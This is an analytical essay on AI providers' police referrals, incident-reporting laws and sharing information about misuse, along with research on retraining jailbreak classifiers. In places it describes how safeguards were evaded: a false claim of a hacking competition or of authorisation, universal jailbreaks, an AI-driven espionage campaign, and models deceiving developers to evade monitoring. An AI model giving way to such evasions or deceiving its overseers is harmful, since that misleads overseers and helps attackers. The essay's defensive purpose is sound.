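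The total of over 200 referrals is hard to interpret. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that OpenAI gave no figure for any earlier quarter and didn't name the countries or agencies involved. OpenAI also didn't report how many cases involved a threat to a specific person or how many led to an arrest or charge. Without the number of cases that investigators considered and rejected, nobody outside the company can tell whether its threshold for referral is strict or loose. An increase next quarter could mean more dangerous users, better detection or a lower threshold.

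OpenAI says the referrals are making "a positive difference in disrupting violent plots" and links to two news reports as evidence. One is about a cyberstalking case in Florida. The other is about a 36-year-old farmer in the Brazilian state of Espírito Santo, who allegedly spent two months discussing plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. Brazilian authorities held the farmer for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son. His lawyer denies his guilt.

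Going by these dates, his detention began around June 20, so the referral can't be one of the 200 from the third quarter. And two cases, one of them contested, show very little about the rest.

OpenAI has promised a public report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover July to December 2026. It will include anonymized examples and "relevant data", but OpenAI has not committed to publishing referrals by country or any error rate. The most useful additions would be the number of cases investigated, the number referred and what the police concluded about each referral. OpenAI may not know what the police concluded, since they have no general obligation to tell it.

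### Choosing the threshold

A referral makes sense when the harm it is likely to prevent outweighs the harm it is likely to cause:

p × e × L > (1 − p) × C

Here p is the probability that the user will attack someone, and e is the chance that the police prevent the attack if they are told. L is the harm done by an attack, and C is the harm done by referring someone who would never have attacked. Rearranging gives the lowest probability that justifies a referral:

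p > C / (C + eL)

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a wrongful referral, and police prevent 30% of the attacks they hear about. The threshold for reporting is then about 1 in 300. If wrongful referrals usually led to weeks in custody, and we counted each one as 20 times worse, the threshold would rise to about 6%. So the right threshold depends on what the police do with a report, which the provider doesn't control.

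Now suppose investigators look at 10,000 worrying cases in a year, and 10 of these users would go on to attack someone. The table counts a wrongful referral as 1 unit of harm and an attack as 1,000:

| Policy | People referred | Attackers among them | Other people referred | Attacks prevented | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No referrals | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Strict | 200 | 4 | 196 | 1.2 | 8,996 |
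| Moderate | 600 | 6 | 594 | 1.8 | 8,794 |
| Loose | 2,000 | 7 | 1,993 | 2.1 | 9,893 |

The moderate policy does best. It refers 400 more people than the strict policy, including two more attackers. That is one in 200, which is above the one-in-300 threshold. The loose policy refers another 1,400 people, including only one more attacker, which is far below the threshold. Even under the strict policy, 98% of the people referred would never have attacked anyone.

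These numbers are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If an attack counted as 5,000 units, the loose policy would rank slightly higher. If the extra work of 600 referrals cut the police's success rate from 30% to 20%, the police would prevent 1.2 attacks, the same number as with 200 referrals, but would needlessly visit another 398 people.

The calculation also assumes that a provider must either refer a user to the police or do nothing, but OpenAI now has some milder options. Constantin (2026) reports in *ChatGPT teen safety* that ChatGPT will be able to end a chat when a user seems fixated on violence, and that OpenAI may pause the account after repeated cases. Since July, OpenAI has alerted parents with linked accounts if it deactivates a teenager's account over violence. A parent may be able to do much more than a police officer who has never met the child. But alerting the family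 could be dangerous when a relative is the target. Van Rootselaar's first victims were her mother and half-brother, and the Brazilian farmer allegedly threatened his own son.

### The case for reporting sooner

People who plan attacks often tell somebody. Vossekuil, Fein and colleagues (2002) studied 37 attacks on American schools for the US Secret Service and Department of Education. In 81% of cases, at least one other person knew the attacker was considering or planning something, but only 17% of the attackers had threatened their targets directly. A rule that requires an explicit threat would therefore miss most people like them, which supports OpenAI's more flexible criteria. But the study covered only known attacks, so it can't show how many people say similar things and never hurt anyone.

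A better argument for a lower threshold is that the police can combine the report with information the provider doesn't have. Imagine that one person in a million is planning an attack, and that a certain kind of conversation makes this 100 times more likely. The provider sees a one-in-10,000 risk and, under the earlier assumptions, should stay silent. The police might have records showing that the same person is in crisis and has access to guns, which might also raise the risk by a factor of 100. That evidence would also be too weak to act on alone. But if the two pieces of evidence are independent, the combined risk is about one in 100, well above the one-in-300 threshold.

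This may be close to what happened at Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had the conversations, and the police knew about the mental health visits and the guns.

A provider that reported every user with a one-in-10,000 chance of carrying out an attack would report 9,999 other people for each attacker. To avoid this, the provider could consult the police in stages. It could first ask a specialist unit whether the unit already had serious concerns about a person, and send the conversation only if it did. The police would still learn that an AI company was worried about that person, so the unit would need strict rules against keeping the names of people it had no concerns about. But asking first would harm privacy much less than sending thousands of transcripts.

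### The civil-liberties case

The strongest reason for caution is that most of the people referred will be harmless, and an encounter with the police can harm them. The Washington Post's database of fatal police shootings in the United States records signs of mental illness in about a fifth of the people killed. An armed visit may be especially dangerous for someone who has spent weeks telling a chatbot about violent thoughts. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it takes into account the distress that unnecessary police involvement can cause individuals and families.

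An innocent explanation may also come too late to protect the user. The New York Times reported in 2022 on a father in San Francisco who photographed his toddler's infection for a doctor. Google's systems flagged the pictures as child abuse, and Google closed his account and reported him. The police investigated and cleared him, but Google refused to restore the account. His case involved photographs, which are easier to judge than a conversation about something that might happen.

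The evidence a provider gives the police can be one-sided. In the Brazilian case, according to Rijo, the farmer's lawyer argues that OpenAI gave investigators only the farmer's messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If that is true, nobody reading the file could tell whether he was answering a question, continuing a story or developing an idea that the chatbot had raised. The replies might also have made him look worse, but either way the court should see them. The farmer spent 54 days in custody in a case that started with those messages, and he may be innocent or a serious danger to his son.

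In his case, a US company also told a US agency, which told a foreign government. That may be reasonable when a child in a democracy is in danger, but it would be much more worrying in a country where the police treat criticism of the government as a violent threat. OpenAI hasn't published where its referrals go, so outsiders can't check whether it treats such countries differently.

Finally, people with violent thoughts may be less likely to confide in a system that could report them, and so miss a response that might calm them down and direct them to help. *Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states with different rules for therapists and found that mandatory duties to warn raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients kept quiet or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is a single study of changes across states, and many chatbot users will never read the referral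 policy, so the effect could be quite different for chatbots. But it is a good reason not to assume that a stricter duty always saves lives.

These arguments mostly justify a higher threshold for reporting where the police are likely to be heavy-handed, and much more care over what the provider sends. They don't justify silence about a credible plan to kill someone.

### What therapists' duties can teach

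The best-known legal precedent is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969, a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist informed the campus police, who detained the patient briefly and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and the patient killed her about two months later. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists have a duty to use reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten.

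Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the Tumbler Ridge school, relies on this line of cases. As McIntyre reports, Stacey argues that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT acted much like a therapist for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

OpenAI's reply is probably right about the statute, but it doesn't settle whether courts should create a comparable duty. One argument against doing so is that a therapist has professional training, knows the patient and sees perhaps a few dozen people a week, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and usually sees only their text. But if, as the plaintiffs claim, two trained reviewers read a conversation and recommended a referral, the company's position was much closer to the therapist's. A duty that applied only after human review would not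 make the company responsible for messages its staff never read. It might also give a company a reason to review fewer conversations, so the rule would need a safeguard against that.

In California, therapists can now be held liable for failing to protect others only if a patient has communicated a serious threat of violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. OpenAI's April criteria are broader because they don't require a stated target. The company has therefore promised to report some cases that a California therapist might have no duty to report, while arguing in court that it had no duty at all.

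The original case also shows that a provider's plan must include more than calling the police. The psychologist did report the patient, and the police released him.

### What child-abuse reporting can teach

US law already requires online providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, run by the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC). OpenAI made 126,597 such reports in the first half of 2026, or about 700 a day, which is roughly 300 times its daily rate of police referrals in the third quarter.

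There are good reasons to treat abusive images and violent talk differently. An abusive image is usually evidence of a crime that has already happened, and software can often match it to a known file, whereas a referral about violence is mostly a prediction. The volume of CyberTipline reports is therefore a poor guide to how often a provider should report violent talk, but the system does show what happens when the recipient gets more reports than it can handle.

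The CyberTipline received more than 36 million reports from all companies in 2023. Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024), at the Stanford Internet Observatory, interviewed people at NCMEC, technology companies and police forces. Officers said they couldn't keep up with the reports and struggled to tell which ones involved a child in immediate danger. Many reports lacked basic information, such as who the suspect was or why the file was suspicious. By the estimates the researchers collected, only about 5% to 8% of reports led to an arrest. This suggests that many hours go into cases that produce no result, though it doesn't prove that the other reports were useless, since many concern people abroad.

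At two a day, OpenAI's referrals are unlikely to overwhelm the FBI, but referrals could overwhelm a small police force, and other AI companies may start sending reports too. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* announced support for child-safety investigators. Offering police similar help with threats of violence would be sensible before the number of referrals grows.

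### Should the law require referrals?

Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that nobody inspects the safety systems except the companies that profit from the technology. Marple wants an independent authority with power over AI companies. In Canada, Owen and Hayes urged the government in February to include chatbots in a revised Online Harms Act. British Columbia is suing OpenAI instead, which may be a slow way to get clear rules. Lee argues in *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part* that the province's legal theory is new and faces real obstacles.

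A clear advantage of a legal duty to report is that it could set one standard and require companies to keep records that a regulator could inspect. At present, each company can set its own threshold, change it without telling anyone and later say that it would have acted differently.

But a law that punishes companies only for failing to report would push them to report almost everything, because they would face little penalty for a wrongful referral. Police would then receive a flood of weak reports, as the officers in the Stanford interviews did. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits may already be pushing companies to over-report, since none wants to be sued next. A better law would penalize carelessness in both referring users and failing to report them, and would protect a provider that investigated properly and made a reasonable decision, whether or not it reported the user.

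A reporting law should distinguish between a duty to report what a company finds and a duty to search. The US child-abuse law requires companies to report abuse they find but doesn't require them to look for it. If the government ordered companies to scan private conversations, US courts might treat the companies as its agents, and the constitutional limits on government searches could then apply. Defendants could argue that the evidence was inadmissible, which could make some dangerous people harder to convict.

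### What a referral should contain

Suppose the fired technician stops asking about the hospital's network and starts writing about hurting a former manager, and investigators decide to report this to the police. The officer who receives the report needs to find the technician, judge whether the threat is real and decide how quickly to act.

A report to the police should start with the user's name, contact details and likely location, along with how the provider knows each. A verified ID is much better evidence than an email address, and more than one person may use an account. The provider also has to know which police force to contact. OpenAI promised direct points of contact in Canada only after the attack.

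The provider should send the officer the exact messages in order, with dates and times, including ChatGPT's replies and any refusals. A summary can help, but it shouldn't replace the text, because the software or person who wrote it may have misunderstood a joke or a story. The provider should include enough of the surrounding conversation to make the meaning clear, but it doesn't need to send the technician's questions about a divorce or an illness unless they bear on the threat. It should keep whatever it doesn't send in case a court orders its release.

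A report to the police should separate what the user wrote from what the investigators inferred. For example, "the user asked when the manager leaves work" is a fact, while "the user appears to be planning an ambush" is an interpretation. The investigators should also include any evidence against their interpretation, such as the user's long history of writing crime fiction, and disclose any disagreement among themselves. About a dozen people at OpenAI reportedly debated the Tumbler Ridge account, and a bare statement that the company had or hadn't found a threat would have hidden that debate.

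A report to the police should say whether a person has reviewed the material. Grossman and colleagues found that some CyberTipline reports don't make clear whether an employee viewed the file. In the United States, an employee's viewing can affect whether the police may open the file without a warrant. Knowing whether someone viewed it also helps an officer judge how much to rely on the report. A referral about possible violence should always come from a person and include that person's qualifications and a number where the police can reach them at any hour.

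The provider should say how soon it thinks an attack could happen and what would change that estimate. Otherwise, an officer with 50 unranked reports has to read them all to find the most urgent one. If the technician had stated a date, the police would need to respond within hours. If the technician had expressed anger but no plan, they might check their records and perhaps arrange a conversation with someone trained in mental health.

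The police need to know whether the provider has banned the technician's account, whether the technician knows about the ban, and whether they have opened another account. A ban could make an angry person angrier and cut off the best source of information about what they plan to do next. The provider should ask the police before it acts if there is time, and otherwise act and tell them immediately.

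After sending a report, the provider should keep it up to date. If it finds a second account, as OpenAI did too late, it should tell the police. If it realizes that it identified the wrong person or misread a piece of fiction, it should correct the report just as quickly. It should also ask the police what they found, even if they can answer only "credible", "not credible" or "unknown". After a few hundred answers, it could estimate how often its referrals are right and use that estimate, instead of invented numbers, to set the reporting threshold.

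## What should be reported to regulators and shared with other providers?

When a provider refers a user to the police, it warns them about one person. Regulators and other providers need different information, such as how that person got past the safeguards and whether the same method would work on other models. Three US states and the European Union have passed laws that require some incident reports, but the state laws mostly cover catastrophes and leave out most of the misuse that providers deal with.

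### What the laws require

California, New York and Illinois define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. The wording appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), which is an archived copy of the Californian law, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315. It covers four situations:

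- someone steals, changes or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), and this leads to death or injury;
- a "catastrophic risk" becomes real and causes harm;
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

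A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

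The EU's AI Act sets a much lower bar. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must report these incidents without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets specific deadlines. According to the code's statement of objectives, included in Zacherl's *Code of Practice* (2025), following the code is not conclusive proof of compliance with the Act. According to Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act*, the code also leaves the reporting criteria open, which gives providers some leeway.

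| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | August 2, 2025, with enforcement from August 2, 2026 |
| What providers must report | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Critical safety incidents | Serious incidents |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a finding or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
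| If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | The same | The same | No separate deadline |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General | The EU's AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
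| Public summary | Yearly from 2027 | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly from 2029 | Not specified |

The EU dates come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). In New York, a developer that has warned the police within 24 hours must still report to the new office within 72 hours (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

State reporting deadlines start at different points. Suppose a provider finds strong evidence of an incident on the 1st of the month and confirms it on the 12th. New York and Illinois would require a report by the 4th, because their deadlines run from when the provider reasonably believes an incident has occurred. California's deadline runs from when the provider discovers the incident. If discovery means confirmation, the report isn't due until the 27th.

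Even reporting within 72 hours is far too slow to stop an attack in progress, so the provider has to do that itself. A report mainly helps others prepare for the next attack.

The state reports are also too short to help much with that. They cover the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a "short and plain statement" of what happened. The states' reporting forms also include a question about whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. A developer doesn't have to explain which safeguard failed. New York's new office may later require more information through its own rules.

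The EU code is much better in this respect. A provider's initial report covers the harm, the chain of events and the response so far. The provider then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The final report must analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed or were circumvented.

### Three test cases

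The three invented examples below show the gaps in these definitions. In each one, all four laws are assumed to cover both the provider and the incident.

Suppose the fired technician shuts down the hospital's network with a model's help. The attack does $40 million of damage, and a patient dies because treatment comes too late. No state law would require a report, since the harm is far below the thresholds of 50 casualties or $1 billion. On a plain reading, even a $2 billion attack would fall outside the definition if the technician directed each step, because helping a human attacker counts only if the help is with one of the listed weapons, and a cyberattack counts only if the model carries it out without meaningful human oversight.

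AI agents make that condition hard to apply. In the 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code, Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at a few important decisions. It is unclear whether that counts as meaningful oversight.

The 24-hour rule is also limited to dangers that come from a critical safety incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people and wounded 27. On the same plain reading, a provider would not have to report a case like that to any of the three states.

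The EU code would require the provider to report the hospital attack within five days because it was a cyberattack, or possibly within two if the disruption was irreversible. But the deadline is counted from when the provider learns that its model was involved, and nobody may ever connect the attack with a conversation. To reduce this problem, the code has providers check police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases.

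Suppose a researcher finds a universal jailbreak for biological weapons in a model already on the market, and tells the provider before anyone has used it to do harm. The state laws don't require a report. They require a developer to report certain deception by a model even if nobody gets hurt, but they don't cover a user who deceives the model. The EU code defines a near miss as a situation that could have become a serious incident but didn't. Its incident-reporting commitment, though, mentions near misses only as something to include in a report on a serious incident. A near miss can also be a reason for the provider to update its safety report on the model, which might bring the jailbreak to the AI Office's attention indirectly.

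In June 2026, a jailbreak led the US government to restrict Claude Fable 5 within days of the model's release. But the discovery of that jailbreak would not by itself have counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53.

A regulator that receives reports only after major harm will also learn slowly. If a provider has 50 serious evasions a year and one in 200 leads to major harm, the regulator will get one report every four years on average, rather than the 50 a year it would get if the provider reported every serious evasion.

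Finally, if a provider bans a propaganda group and the group comes back with new accounts, no state law requires a report. The EU code probably doesn't either, unless the campaign breached fundamental-rights law or did other serious harm. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a likely Russian operation that came back and used ChatGPT to write video prompts, apparently for other AI models. Its main Africa-focused account on X had only 172 followers, according to OpenAI, so a regulator could reasonably ignore the operation. But the information was useful to other AI companies, because one of them may have been making the videos.

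### What providers publish by choice

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish threat reports about misuse they have found, which contain far more information about the adversary than the state laws require. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that combined manual use of ChatGPT with an automated chatbot. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) explains how a covert campaign used ChatGPT to help automate its social media work.

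Threat reports sometimes also describe how safeguards performed. Google Threat Intelligence Group (2025) reports in *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* that Gemini first refused to help a hacker linked to China, but gave useful answers after the person claimed to be in a hacking competition. Anthropic disclosed that it detected the Claude Code espionage campaign in mid-September 2025 and spent the next ten days investigating it and banning accounts. This is rare evidence of how long a provider takes to act, although the ten days are counted from detection rather than from the first detectable sign of misuse.

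OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) is a good example of what these reports reveal and what they leave out. The banned accounts promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts in Israel. The operators wrote to ChatGPT in Russian, told it to remove any linguistic traces of Russian from its English comments, and used VPNs, which hide a user's location, because OpenAI doesn't serve Russia. OpenAI matched the output to posts on five platforms. It also found that 34 of the 36 articles it checked on the institute's website were copies of other people's work.

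OpenAI was open about the campaign's limited reach. Most posts got few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

The report contains much less about detection. OpenAI doesn't say how many accounts there were, when the first one was opened or how long it took to ban them. The institute's website dates from February 2025, eighteen months before the report, but that doesn't show when the operators started using ChatGPT. OpenAI also doesn't say whether ChatGPT refused any of the requests, or whether the same people had used earlier accounts.

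OpenAI also does not explain how it found the campaign, saying only that the case began as an investigation into AI-generated social media posts. If a classifier flagged the accounts, automated detection worked, but if an analyst noticed the posts online first, it had probably missed the campaign until then.

The most important omission from OpenAI's threat reports is the campaigns it missed. A company that catches half of all influence campaigns and one that catches a fiftieth could publish identical reports. Providers can't list cases they don't know about, but they could disclose how long each known case went undetected and how many they learned about from outsiders. OpenAI publishes regular figures on other subjects, including 620 government requests for non-content user data in the first half of 2026, but not on evasions.

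Public incident databases have the same gaps because they depend on published accounts. The OECD's *OpenAI Blocks Russian ChatGPT Accounts Used for Disinformation Campaign* (2026) is an AI-generated entry about this campaign in an international incident monitor. It mentions the VPNs and the copied academic work but lacks the figures that OpenAI never released.

### Lessons from aviation and computer security

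In 1974, the crew of a United Airlines flight misunderstood their clearance to approach an airport near Washington and narrowly avoided hitting a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and crashed, killing all 92 people on board.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach everyone. Pilots, controllers and others report near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. NASA can't punish anyone, and the Federal Aviation Administration, which can, has agreed not to use the reports for enforcement. It also generally waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within 10 days. These protections don't cover crimes or accidents.

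AI providers could copy much of this, including the independent recipient. But somebody could read about an AI incident and repeat it on purpose, which pilots don't usually have to worry about.

Computer security researchers have more experience with that problem. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately and publishes the details later. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, generally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw. If the fix arrives in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing so that users can install it.

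A weakness in a language model can be harder to handle because it may have no complete fix and may affect several companies. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard flaw reports, legal protection for researchers who act in good faith, and better ways to pass a report to every company affected. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) recommends combining mandatory reports, voluntary reports and reports from the public. This seems right for misuse, since mandatory reports alone would leave out the near misses that outsiders find.

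### Warning other providers

The state laws do very little to inform other providers. Agencies may pass incident reports to other parts of government, but the laws don't provide for sending them to other developers. The yearly summaries will contain only anonymized and aggregated information, which will be almost useless if there are one or two incidents a year.

Other providers could often benefit from the details. When Jain and colleagues replayed successful attacks against different models, 12% of the trials succeeded. If each of four other providers independently had a 12% chance of being vulnerable to the same attack, the chance that at least one was vulnerable would be

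1 − 0.88⁴ ≈ 40%

Jain and colleagues tested the manipulation of AI agents, so the figure for misuse could be quite different. Similar models may also share weaknesses, which would make the independence assumption wrong. But even a much lower figure would justify a warning when the subject is biological weapons.

In 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed to share information about threats and weaknesses. Outsiders know little about how much they exchange, and companies outside the forum may not get the warnings. Competitors also have to be careful that sharing information doesn't break antitrust law. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protected companies from antitrust liability when they shared signs of a hacking attack, and a similar rule could cover sharing ways of evading moderation.

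A useful warning to other providers would include the type of evasion, the subject of the requests, whether the answers were good enough to help someone, and the fix. It can leave out account details, which are riskier to share. Companies that receive the warning should tell the sender whether the method worked against their own models. If it failed, the sender would learn which safeguards might have stopped it.

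### A minimum record

The same short record could go to regulators and other providers. The example below assumes the technician got some help from a model but never broke into the hospital's network.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm or near miss | Near miss: the model gave two useful answers, but no break-in followed |
| How the provider found out | Its own account monitoring |
| Which layers worked | The model refused seven of nine requests, the real-time classifier missed the other two, and offline analysis flagged the account |
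| Time to action | First sign on October 3 at 9:10, first flag at 13:40, account banned on October 4 at 8:00, second account banned on October 9 at 8:00 |
| Class of evasion | False claim of authorisation, then return under a new account |
| Accounts involved | Two, belonging to one person |
| Fix | New training examples for the classifier, with a date for retesting |

The record includes several times because a single figure may not show what caused a delay. The provider took 22 hours and 50 minutes to ban the first account, and 18 hours and 20 minutes of that came after the flag, so it needs faster review more than a faster detector. The technician then continued with a second account, and the provider took almost six days to stop them. Reporting only the first ban would make the response look about six times as fast as it was.

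Listing every layer of safeguards helps readers tell whether a detector failed or people didn't act on a warning. In the Tumbler Ridge case, OpenAI's software flagged the first account and reviewers read the conversations. If the record had said only "safeguards failed", engineers would have tried to fix the wrong stage.

Providers should also report how each incident was discovered. If outsiders alerted a provider to 30 of its 100 incidents, its own process had missed at least those 30. The true number would be higher, since outsiders don't find everything either. If a provider lacks information, it should write "unknown". The EU code has a similar rule for missing details.

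Regulators couldn't cope with a full record of every evasion. A reasonable rule would require providers to file one within 72 hours when an evasion causes serious harm, or when a universal jailbreak gets useful answers about weapons of mass destruction or major cyberattacks from a model on the market. The same deadline could apply when a banned group returns and gets such answers. Providers could report everything else as quarterly totals by class of evasion.

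The provider should file one record per weakness. For example, Timm and colleagues used random search to find 63 universal attacks on Grok 4.5, many of which probably exploited the same few weaknesses. Sixty-three separate reports would waste the regulator's time and make it harder to see what needed fixing.

### Would reporting do more harm than good?

A detailed report could teach attackers, and the risk is serious if it contains working prompts, but a regulator rarely needs those to understand what went wrong. Providers could publish a version with only the class of evasion, the layers that failed, the times and the fix. An attacker would learn almost nothing new from reading, for example, that a user falsely claimed to have authorisation. The technical details could go through a restricted channel to the few people who have to test or fix other models. Even within that channel, it would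 be safer for the provider that discovered the evasion to keep the working examples and share them on request, because a central collection would be an obvious target for thieves.

Delayed publication would also help. Since Anthropic can often adjust its classifiers within 10 days, the 90-day limit common in computer security should be long enough for most weaknesses. The regulator could extend the limit for a fundamental flaw, but shouldn't extend it indefinitely, since independent researchers can't check a fix they don't know about. Delay is much less useful for open-weight models, because developers can't update the copies that people have already downloaded.

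Reports could also expose users, including innocent ones. The minimum record contains the number of accounts but no names or conversations. This may not be enough to protect users, since anyone who knows the hospital could identify "a technician fired by a regional hospital". The public version should use a vaguer description, such as "a former employee of a health organisation".

The provider still has to keep the evidence, in case the report turns out to be wrong. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that the European Commission wants providers to track relevant information before a serious incident happens, because that information can easily be lost by the time they learn of one. The EU code requires providers to keep incident records for at least five years. That period is reasonable for the conversations involved in an incident, but the requirement would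 not justify keeping other users' conversations.

Liability is probably the hardest objection to answer. A company that admits its classifier missed an attack may be giving evidence to people who want to sue it. All three state laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests, but that alone doesn't keep a document out of a lawsuit. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, though act legal points out that it remains to be seen whether this will hold in practice.

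The aviation system suggests a compromise. The law could prevent regulators and plaintiffs from using a near-miss report against the company that filed it promptly and honestly. Regulators and plaintiffs could still obtain the underlying logs by the usual legal routes, so a company couldn't hide a fact by putting it in a report. The protection shouldn't apply when people were seriously harmed, or when the company knew about a weakness and deliberately left it open.

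Protection makes reporting less risky, but some companies may still prefer not to report. New York's maximum penalty for a first violation is $1 million. It applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so it is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. The chance of getting caught may also be low. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions.

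Illinois will require large developers to hire independent auditors every year from 2028. As Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains, the audits cover the law's requirements for safety frameworks, and incident reporting is in a different section. But each framework must describe how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, so an auditor would have good reason to compare the company's internal incident log with the reports it filed.

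## How can a provider learn from evasions and show that its safeguards work?

The fired technician got two useful answers by falsely claiming authorisation, and the fix in the incident record was new training examples for the classifier. Adding only those two conversations would achieve little, since the next person will word the claim differently. The provider needs a fix that covers the whole class of evasion without blocking real security testers, and evidence that the fix works.

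### From one evasion to a better detector

A provider can learn from evasions through a repair loop. When it finds an evasion, it has a language model write many variants and retrains or adjusts the detector on them. It then tests the new version for false positives, deploys it and searches old logs for earlier uses of the same method.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of responding this way to a handful of examples. They took one successful example of each of six types of jailbreak and had a language model write up to 1,000 variants per type. They then trained a classifier on the variants and on ordinary conversations. The attack success rate fell by 99.6% for new attacks of the same types and by 93.6% for modified versions that weren't in the training data. Much of the reduction came from the variants. When the classifier was trained on repeated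 copies of the original examples instead, 12% of attacks still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% with the full set of variants.

The classifier refused hardly any more ordinary messages than before, although this was partly because its harmless training examples came from the same collection as the test. A bigger limitation is that the modified attacks were fixed in advance, so nobody adapted them to the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues also assume that the provider can recognize a successful jailbreak afterwards. The provider can't learn from an evasion that nobody notices, and if a single answer can do serious damage, retraining afterwards is too late to prevent it.

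*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a more automated loop that Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has used since April 2026. Staff confirm a new threat and supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 more, half of them harmless. When the threat is a new subject, such as help with gambling, the harmless examples cover the same subject, so the detector can't succeed by flagging every mention of it. The system keeps all the examples that the current detector classifies wrongly or with low confidence, and only some of the rest. It then trains a new detector on these and on the examples from earlier rounds.

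| Threat | Recall, original detector | Recall, after repair | False positive rate, original detector | False positive rate, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help with gambling | 42.6% | 98.9% | 17.8% | 1.5% |
| Jailbreaks using role play | 97.4% | 97.7% | 66.9% | 1.7% |

The original detector caught nearly all the role-play jailbreaks, but only because it also flagged two-thirds of the harmless role play. A provider that looked only for missed attacks would never have fixed this problem.

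Each repair took 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of staff time, while Sangfor's manual process took 40 to 90 hours. The 16 hours are counted from when staff begin to confirm the threat and exclude the time before anyone notices it. Over two months, the loop dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. It failed on attacks in a language that the example-writing models handled poorly. The loop also handles only single requests and single exchanges, so it doesn't help against a task split over several turns.

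Noticing a new threat is probably the hardest part to automate. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a detector that updates itself when it receives unusual prompts, often within two training steps. When Ming and colleagues tested it on a kind of political misinformation, it scored 19 out of 100, because the text looked ordinary and never triggered an update. Sangfor therefore also uses customer complaints, its own red team, security forums and a search for clusters of conversations unlike the training data. Automatic alarms also need checking, since the one in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) went off in 14 of 90 trials on traffic with no new type of harm.

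### Repairs that make things worse

An adversary who knows about the loop could try to feed it misleading examples. Sangfor keeps a person at the first step partly for this reason. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a system that works without human intervention and chooses new jailbreak datasets partly by their popularity. This seems risky because anyone can publish a dataset and popularity is easy to fake.

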